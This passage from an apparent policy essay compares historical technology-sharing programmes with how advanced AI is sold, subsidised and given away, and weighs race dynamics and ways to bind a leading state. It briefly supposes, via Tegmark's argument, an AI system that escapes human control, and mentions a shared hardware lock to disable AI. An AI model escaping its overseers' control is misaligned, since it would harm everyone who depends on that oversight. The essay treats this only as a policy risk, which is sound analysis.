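The five questions have different answers for AI that people buy, AI that someone subsidises and AI that they receive as a gift.

| | Commercial sales | Subsidised access | Gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How much?** | Tens of billions of dollars in chips for Qatar alone | Free chatbots, with limits on the best models | Open-weight models, training, small aid projects |
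| **Whom does it reach?** | Those who can pay | Over a billion people, few of them in the poorest countries | Anyone with computing power and skills |
| **How soon?** | Same day for most models, 18 months for Qatar's chips | Often the same day | Usually months behind the best closed models |
| **On what conditions?** | Security checks, US export rules | Company terms, advertising or use of data | Usually few |
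| **How revocable?** | Online access at once, installed chips hardly at all | At once | Released models not at all, aid at the next payment |

Most access to advanced AI has come from sales and free versions, both of which companies had commercial reasons to offer. Under the strict definition of benefit-sharing, little of this access counts as sharing by a leading state. The American government has mainly decided who may buy, and even its most generous explanation for allowing exports appeals to American interests. The International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) quotes an official who says that continued American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies.

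Gifts to the poorest countries have been tiny. In January 2026 OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced $50 million in money, technology and technical help to bring AI to 1,000 African health clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That is $50,000 per clinic, which could make a real difference to a nurse with no doctor nearby. The whole commitment is less than 1 per cent of what Congress gives PEPFAR, the American AIDS programme, in a single year.

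None of this has involved sharing much power. Starmer could ask for an exemption but had no vote on the ban. The 33 American consortia sell products without offering buyers a say in what developers build next. A country that joins the World AI Cooperation Organization may gain a say in its meetings, but DeepSeek and Alibaba will still decide which models to release, within whatever limits Beijing sets.

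## What carries over from the past cases to AI, and what does not

The past cases differ most in whom they reached and in how easily the giver could stop.

| Case | How much? | Whom did it reach? | How soon? | On what conditions? | How revocable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Marshall Plan** | 1.2% of US output a year | 16 countries, with about one in nine of the world's people | Three years after the war | Trade, budget and currency rules | Future instalments only |
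| **Atoms for Peace** | Small grants, much training | 41 countries and West Berlin by 1959, but power agreements mainly for rich ones | After eight years of secrecy | Peaceful use, usually with inspection | Fuel yes, knowledge no |
| **Soviet aid to China** | Factories worth 46% of China's 1949 output, mostly paid for | One ally | Within a few years of the alliance | Payment, a naval base, mining rights | Experts and undelivered machines |
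| **GPS** | A free signal | Anyone with a receiver | 17 years from offer to full accuracy | None | Yes, region by region |
| **PEPFAR** | 0.02% of US output in 2026 | 20.6 million patients in 2024 | Seven years after treatment existed | Rules on how to spend the money | Yes, as in 2025 |
| **COVID-19 vaccines** | Nearly 2 billion doses through COVAX | 146 countries | First doses in 11 weeks, most much later | Few | Undelivered doses only |
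| **Advanced AI to 2026** | Mostly sales and free chatbots | Over a billion users, few in the poorest countries | Often the same day | Export rules, company terms | Online access in hours, downloaded models never |

GPS was the only past case that was open to everyone without conditions, and the only one in which an extra user cost the giver nothing. Atoms for Peace, which Amodei chose as the precedent for his entente, was one of the smallest programmes financially and gave away mostly knowledge.

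### The case for expecting a leader to share

The proposals for sharing AI rely on three premises: a leader gains when its partners prosper, AI is cheap to copy and so sharing it costs the leader little, and a rival will make its own offer if the leader holds back. Optimists conclude that a leader will share widely.

The Marshall Plan supports the first premise, since Europe's recovery gave the United States richer customers and stronger allies. But the United States would also have gained from a richer Latin America, where it offered mostly loans. In 2021 economists at the IMF expected rich countries to gain trillions of dollars from a $50 billion vaccination plan, yet those countries did not provide the money. Governments seem to act on shared gains mainly when the gains come soon and go to people who can lobby for them. AI may meet these conditions better, because a country that adopts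 American systems starts paying American companies at once. That gives the United States good reason to court large markets such as India or Brazil, but little reason to subsidise a country as poor as Niger.

AI could also make partners less useful to a leading power. Suppose an American insurer pays a firm in the Philippines $8 an hour to process claims, and an AI system can do the work for $1. The insurer saves money, but the Philippines loses export earnings and can buy fewer American goods. Dennis and colleagues warn that automation could erode many low- and middle-income countries' advantage in labour-intensive work. If a leading power could use machines at home to make most of what it now imports, and its own citizens could afford to buy those goods, it would lose much of the economic motive to share its gains that the United States had in 1948.

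The best reply is that a leader would still want things it could not easily produce, such as minerals, electricity for data centres and specialised machinery. The United States needed Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea to make its controls on AI chips work. Countries that supply such things would keep their bargaining power, but most of the poorest countries have nothing comparable to offer.

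The second premise, that AI is cheap to copy, holds for models but not for the chips that run them. Suppose a chip could spend an hour running either an AI engineer for a company in Chicago that would pay $20 or an AI doctor for a clinic in Malawi that can pay $1. Copying either model costs almost nothing, but serving the clinic costs the chip's owner $19 in lost income. This loss grows as AI becomes more useful to rich customers, unless the supply of chips rises fast enough to bring the price down. So although a model can be shared like the GPS signal, the capacity to run it is scarce, as vaccine doses were in early 2021. The shortage need not be as severe as it was for vaccines, because the clinic could use an older model or chips that are idle when it is night in Chicago.

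Easy copying also makes a dangerous model harder to contain, since a friendly recipient can pass it on or thieves can steal it. One answer is to let others use a model without handing it over. Under what Dennis and colleagues call structured access, users send requests over the internet, and the developer keeps the model and limits what users can do with it. Another is to share narrow tools, such as software that detects crop disease. Even rivals can share information when it makes both safer. For example, the United States gives China satellite-tracking data because a collision in orbit would endanger both countries' spacecraft.

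As for the third premise, rivalry does explain much of the past sharing. Soviet offers of reactors gave the United States a reason to keep its offer open, and Chinese open-weight models now give other countries an alternative to American ones. But rivalry also gives a leader reasons to withhold, as with American chip controls, and it directs help towards the countries that both sides want to win over. It can also lead one side to obstruct the other's help, as when the American military disparaged Chinese vaccines in the Philippines.

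A further problem with the entente strategy is that it aims to end rivalry. A coalition that won a decisive lead in AI would lose one of the main pressures on it to keep its promise to share its gains. Amodei hoped that the strategy might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet collapse left the democracies without a serious competitor. After the real 1991, American development aid fell from about 0.2 per cent of national income that year to 0.1 per cent by 1997, according to OECD figures, partly because of efforts to cut the budget deficit. PEPFAR later showed that a large programme could begin without a rival, but it began 12 years after the Soviet Union broke up.

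Together, the premises support a narrower conclusion than the optimistic one. A leader has good reasons to share with useful allies, paying customers and countries that a rival is courting. It also has little reason to withhold things that are cheap to provide and hard to misuse. But the premises do not guarantee that help will reach people who need it most and have little to offer in return.

### A simple rule and where it fails

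A rule of thumb can bring these considerations together. It is an illustration and has no statistical basis. A leader shares when

S + C + M > H + R

where S is the strategic value of sharing, C its commercial value and M the moral value that the leader's public and officials place on it. H is the cost at home, and R is the risk that recipients will misuse what they get or that the leader will lose its advantage.

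| Case | Value of sharing to the leader | Cost and risk | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1948 | High strategic and commercial value, some moral value | Substantial cost, little risk | Share | Large grants |
| India, 1960s | High strategic value, some commercial value | Low cost, and a risk that officials thought they could manage | Share with conditions | Reactors, fuel and training, then a nuclear test in 1974 |
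| Africa, early 2021 | High moral value, economic gains spread thinly | Very high cost, since citizens were waiting for the same doses | Withhold until demand at home falls | Most donations came after mid-2021 |
| Foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | High commercial value, goodwill among allies | Fear of misuse, possibly including access by a China-linked group | Block suspect users, keep serving allies | A ban on all foreign nationals, lifted after 18 days |

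The rule correctly predicts the outcomes in Europe and Africa. It also fits the change from a loan for Britain in 1945 to grants for Europe in 1948, when the strategic value of helping had risen. The rule also predicts the outcome in India, but that case shows a weakness, because a leading power acts on the risk it perceives. Canada and the United States trusted India's promise of peaceful use, which India understood differently.

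The rule fails for the June 2026 order because it assumes that a leading power can weigh each group of users separately. The order cut off Americans and close allies along with any suspect users. A government in a hurry may choose a broad measure that harms its own interests more than a precise one would.

The rule also treats a country as if it were one person adding up gains and losses. By 2022 vaccine was plentiful and sharing it meant giving up less, yet the senators who negotiated that spring's package dropped the money for the global response. In 2025 the United States froze PEPFAR after the presidency changed, although the value of treating patients was the same. Moral value is the hardest term to use honestly, because anyone can explain a generous decision afterwards by saying that the leader must have cared. Testing the rule on AI would require estimating each term before the leader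 decides.

### Access that a leader can switch off

A country that receives a reactor can usually keep running it for some time after a quarrel with the supplier. When the United States stopped sending fuel to India's Tarapur station, India had time to negotiate a replacement from France. A hospital that relies on an online AI model might have only hours to find a replacement if it lost access. The hospital's closest equivalent to the fuel reserve India later sought would be a less capable backup model stored on its own machines.

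Dennis and colleagues point out that a country that suddenly loses a benefit can end up worse off than if it had never received it. Suppose a health ministry has enough money to train 100 radiologists, but it trains 20 and relies on a foreign AI system to read most of its X-rays. If the supplier cuts off access, the ministry is 80 radiologists short and needs years to train them.

But being able to withdraw a technology may also make a leader more willing to share it. Canada could not recover the plutonium from its reactor once India had separated it, whereas an AI company can block a user who breaks its rules. A cautious government might therefore allow online access to a model that it would never let anyone download, which would give the recipient better technology sooner but with less assurance of keeping it.

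A leader can also create the scarcity it later relieves. Dennis and colleagues describe how a state could restrict a technology that trade would otherwise have spread, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. Under the strict definition of benefit-sharing, easing the restriction would count for little. If a country would have bought 10,000 chips on the open market, a licence for 8,000 leaves it worse off than ordinary trade would have, even if the licence looks generous compared with a complete ban.

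Private ownership makes promises about AI harder to keep. Under the Marshall Plan, the American government bought goods from private suppliers and gave them to Europe. It could do the same with AI, but so far it has barely tried. From January 2020 to September 2023, the Export-Import Bank, a federal lender, approved less than $8 million in financing to help other countries buy American AI. Without public money, a promise to share AI needs the consent of both the company that owns the product and the government, which can forbid its export, so either can break the promise.

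Companies have one advantage over governments as a source of benefits, because competition for users can lead them to pass on gains through lower prices. A single dominant company could afford to give away more than several competing ones, but would be under less pressure to do so.

### What the Marshall Plan's share would buy

The Marshall Plan cost about 1.2 per cent of US output a year. The table applies that share to possible gains from AI, assuming current US output is roughly $30 trillion. For comparison, the governments whose aid the OECD tracks gave about $212 billion in 2024, before the deep American cuts of 2025.

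| AI raises US output by | Extra output per year | 1.2% of the extra output | Compared with world aid in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $3 trillion | $36 billion | About one-sixth |
| 59% | $17.7 trillion | $212 billion | Equal |
| 100% | $30 trillion | $360 billion | 1.7 times |

If AI doubled US output, the resulting $360 billion could transform many lives. Divided among the roughly one in ten people worldwide who live on less than $3 a day, it would come to about $440 each per year, or $1.20 a day, before delivery costs. A 10 per cent gain in output would still be enormous by the standards of most new technologies, but the same share of that gain would be less than existing aid.

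The calculation is cautious in one respect, because the Marshall Plan took 1.2 per cent of all US output, not just of recent growth. At that rate the United States could give $360 billion a year now, even without AI. In 2024 it gave about $63 billion, or 0.2 per cent of its national income. A country evidently does not become more generous just because it becomes richer. Output per American has more than quadrupled since 1948 after inflation, while the share given abroad has fallen. Other rich countries give a slightly larger share, but only five of the 31 that Dennis and colleagues cite exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent in 2023.

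Optimists can answer that a small share of a large enough fortune would be sufficient. Bostrom (2025) suggests in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that after an extreme economic boom, a government could fund a worldwide handout with a fraction of 1 per cent of its country's output. If AI multiplied US output by 100, for instance, today's 0.2 per cent would provide $6 trillion a year, or about $730 for every person on Earth. One moderately generous investor or charity with a large stake in a successful company might be able to fund something similar.

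Bostrom also gives reasons to doubt this. Such a boom may not happen, and nobody knows how states or philanthropists would behave after such a large change. Many people and governments also care about their position relative to others, which no amount of growth can satisfy. A leader that wants to stay far ahead militarily may refuse to share computing power even when it has more than its citizens could use.

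### Whose interests sharing serves

Tech Policy Press argues that international benefit-sharing has rarely reduced imbalances of power. Countries that supply genetic material for medical research often do not receive the products that companies develop from it. Governments have agreed that space exploration should benefit all humanity, but most poorer countries still cannot use space technology to develop their economies. AI could follow the same course if countries have to choose between American and Chinese suppliers and come to depend on the one they pick.

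The historical cases support much of this criticism. Washington kept control of Marshall aid and of GPS, and it did not consult recipients before freezing PEPFAR. But a patient can benefit from a drug without gaining any power over its supplier. PEPFAR probably saved more than a million lives a year while leaving the United States in charge, so judging the program only by who held power would leave out most of what it did. Patients' lack of power can still put those benefits at risk, because they have no way to object if the giver changes its mind.

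As a remedy, Tech Policy Press suggests that developing countries use whatever bargaining power they have, such as India's huge market for AI companies. Past cases suggest this can work. Indonesia got better terms on flu vaccines after it withheld virus samples, and India got both an exception to nuclear trade rules and American support for a fuel reserve. Smaller countries would probably have to bargain as a group.

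A moral case for sharing does not depend on what the giver gets in return. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. It begins with two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died for lack of them. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. The seat belt has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

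Gabriel and Kasirzadeh offer five arguments for their claim:

1. People have human rights to essentials such as food and health care, and technology may be the best way to provide them.
2. Those who can do a great deal of good with a technology have a duty not to waste the opportunity.
3. Nobody chooses where to be born, so birthplace should not decide who benefits.
4. Inventors build on knowledge that people all over the world have accumulated.
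5. Global economic rules have helped to create today's inequalities, which strengthens the claims of people whom those rules have harmed.

Proponents of the first argument accept that it has limits. It applies most clearly when people cannot meet a basic need without a particular technology, which proponents concede is not yet true of most uses of AI. It is weaker once people have enough, and it does not specify whether states or companies must act. The fourth argument applies more widely, since every advanced technology draws on accumulated knowledge, but it does not establish how much an inventor owes to everyone else.

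Their standard is demanding because it requires an actual benefit, not just the opportunity to get one. A free chatbot does not meet it for the two billion people without internet access. The standard does not include any right to help govern the technology, so a coalition could satisfy it without sharing power, as long as the benefits arrived.

The past cases do not predict whether a leader in AI will share its gains. Moral arguments helped PEPFAR because evangelical Christians and AIDS activists used them to lobby politicians. A similar campaign for AI would need supporters who cared about foreigners' access to it as well as their own.

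### Whether sharing makes a race safer

The entente strategy offers other countries a share of the benefits while the coalition is still building its lead. In *The Hopium Wars* Tegmark objects that nobody can win such a race. He argues that if the democracies rush to build human-level AI, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety. He believes that developers are closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them. The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but here both would lose if either built a system that escaped control.

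Tegmark proposes that countries go ahead with "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. Each government would set safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft. Developers of human-level general systems would have to wait until they could give numerical evidence of safety. The proposal suggests that the benefits to be shared, such as better medicines, safer roads and customised teaching, do not depend on one coalition winning a decisive lead.

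Supporters of the entente can reply that a country that waits has to trust its rivals to wait too. Tegmark answers that governments would restrain their own companies out of self-interest, since an uncontrollable system would threaten whoever built it. That works only if leaders on both sides accept the danger. Safe tools are also hard to distinguish from dangerous systems, because a model that can find security flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers.

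Even without a loss of control, sharing can make a race more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses a mathematical model of two rival states that must decide whether to deploy a powerful technology before they know how to use it safely, when an accident would harm both. In the model, the effect of helping the weaker state catch up depends on how hostile the two are and how capable the weaker one already is.

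To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a state runs a 2 per cent risk of disaster when it deploys a system it understands fairly well, and that the leader deploys one such system.

- **Moderate hostility:** The weaker state waits because it is behind, so the total risk is 2 per cent. If the leader helps it to catch up, it deploys a system too, and the total rises to about 4 per cent.
- **High hostility and a capable follower:** The weaker state is desperate enough to deploy a system it barely understands, with a 10 per cent risk. The total is about 12 per cent. Helping it to catch up lets it compete more safely and cuts the total to about 4 per cent.

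If relations between the United States and China count as highly hostile, and Chinese developers are close behind, the model implies that narrowing the gap is safer, whereas the entente strategy would widen it. But nobody can measure hostility precisely enough to know which example applies, and sharing based on a wrong estimate could raise the risk it was meant to reduce. The model also implies that sharing safety research can backfire, because it may lead a state to deploy a technology it had considered too dangerous.

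*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Dennis and colleagues argue that a credible promise to share the benefits could reduce the danger by leaving the loser better off, but they note that sharing the technology itself could encourage a state to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of.

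What a leading power shares therefore matters as much as how much it shares. Money, medicines and narrow tools can improve life in the losing country without bringing it much closer to the frontier. Sharing training methods and the most capable models may close the gap, which could be safer or more dangerous depending on the rivalry. Atoms for Peace blurred a similar distinction, since the training that helped countries run research reactors also helped some of them work on weapons.

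### Ways to bind a leader

A leader's promise to share, made before it wins, offers little assurance if the leader can ignore it afterwards. Foreign ownership is one possible remedy. Bostrom proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in the companies developing human-level AI. In one version, investors from any single country could own up to 20 per cent of a leading American company, and the US government would promise not to nationalise it, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell.

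Shares would give foreigners a legal claim to part of the profits, and American investors would have their own reasons to defend shareholders' rights. If the company paid out $500 billion a year, a country with a 1 per cent stake would receive $5 billion. A project owned by the US government, by contrast, would exclude the 96 per cent of the world's people who live outside the United States.

But shares go to people who can afford them. Bostrom accepts that citizens of poor countries would have very little influence and suggests that governments or charities could buy shares for them. Shares also protect a claim to money better than they protect access to a service people need urgently, because the host government could still restrict exports. A foreign pension fund with a stake in Anthropic would have lost the use of Fable 5 in June 2026 like everyone else.

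Hosting data centres locally addresses access more directly. Countries that hosted some of a company's data centres could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its word. Bostrom also imagines a technical lock that would let several governments, perhaps any three out of five, disable important AI hardware together. Each could then punish a broken promise, but only with others' agreement.

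A seized data centre may be of limited use to the host country, which would have the chips but might lack a working copy of the model or the engineers to maintain it. China had a similar problem in 1960, when Soviet experts went home with their technical documents. Spreading data centres across many countries also gives thieves more places to attack. Hosting would protect the country better if local staff could run the site and the agreement let them keep a usable model, but the leader would then lose much of its power to stop misuse.

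Treaties can set amounts and dates that voluntary promises leave vague. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set neither for civilian nuclear aid, which made it hard to say when a supplier had fallen short. An AI treaty could require a fixed quantity of computing time each month, with notice before any interruption and an independent panel to judge disputes. It would still depend on governments obeying it. Congress overrode the American fuel contract with India by passing a new law, and the United States left the World Health Organization with a year's notice.

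Recipients could reduce that risk by asking for lasting benefits early. Before giving up its own AI programme, a country might insist on trained engineers, chips on its own soil and a model it can run without the supplier's permission. A leader worried about misuse could provide an older or narrower model and offer the most dangerous abilities only online. If the leader later broke the agreement, the country would lose access to the best systems but could still run its clinics on the model and chips it already had.
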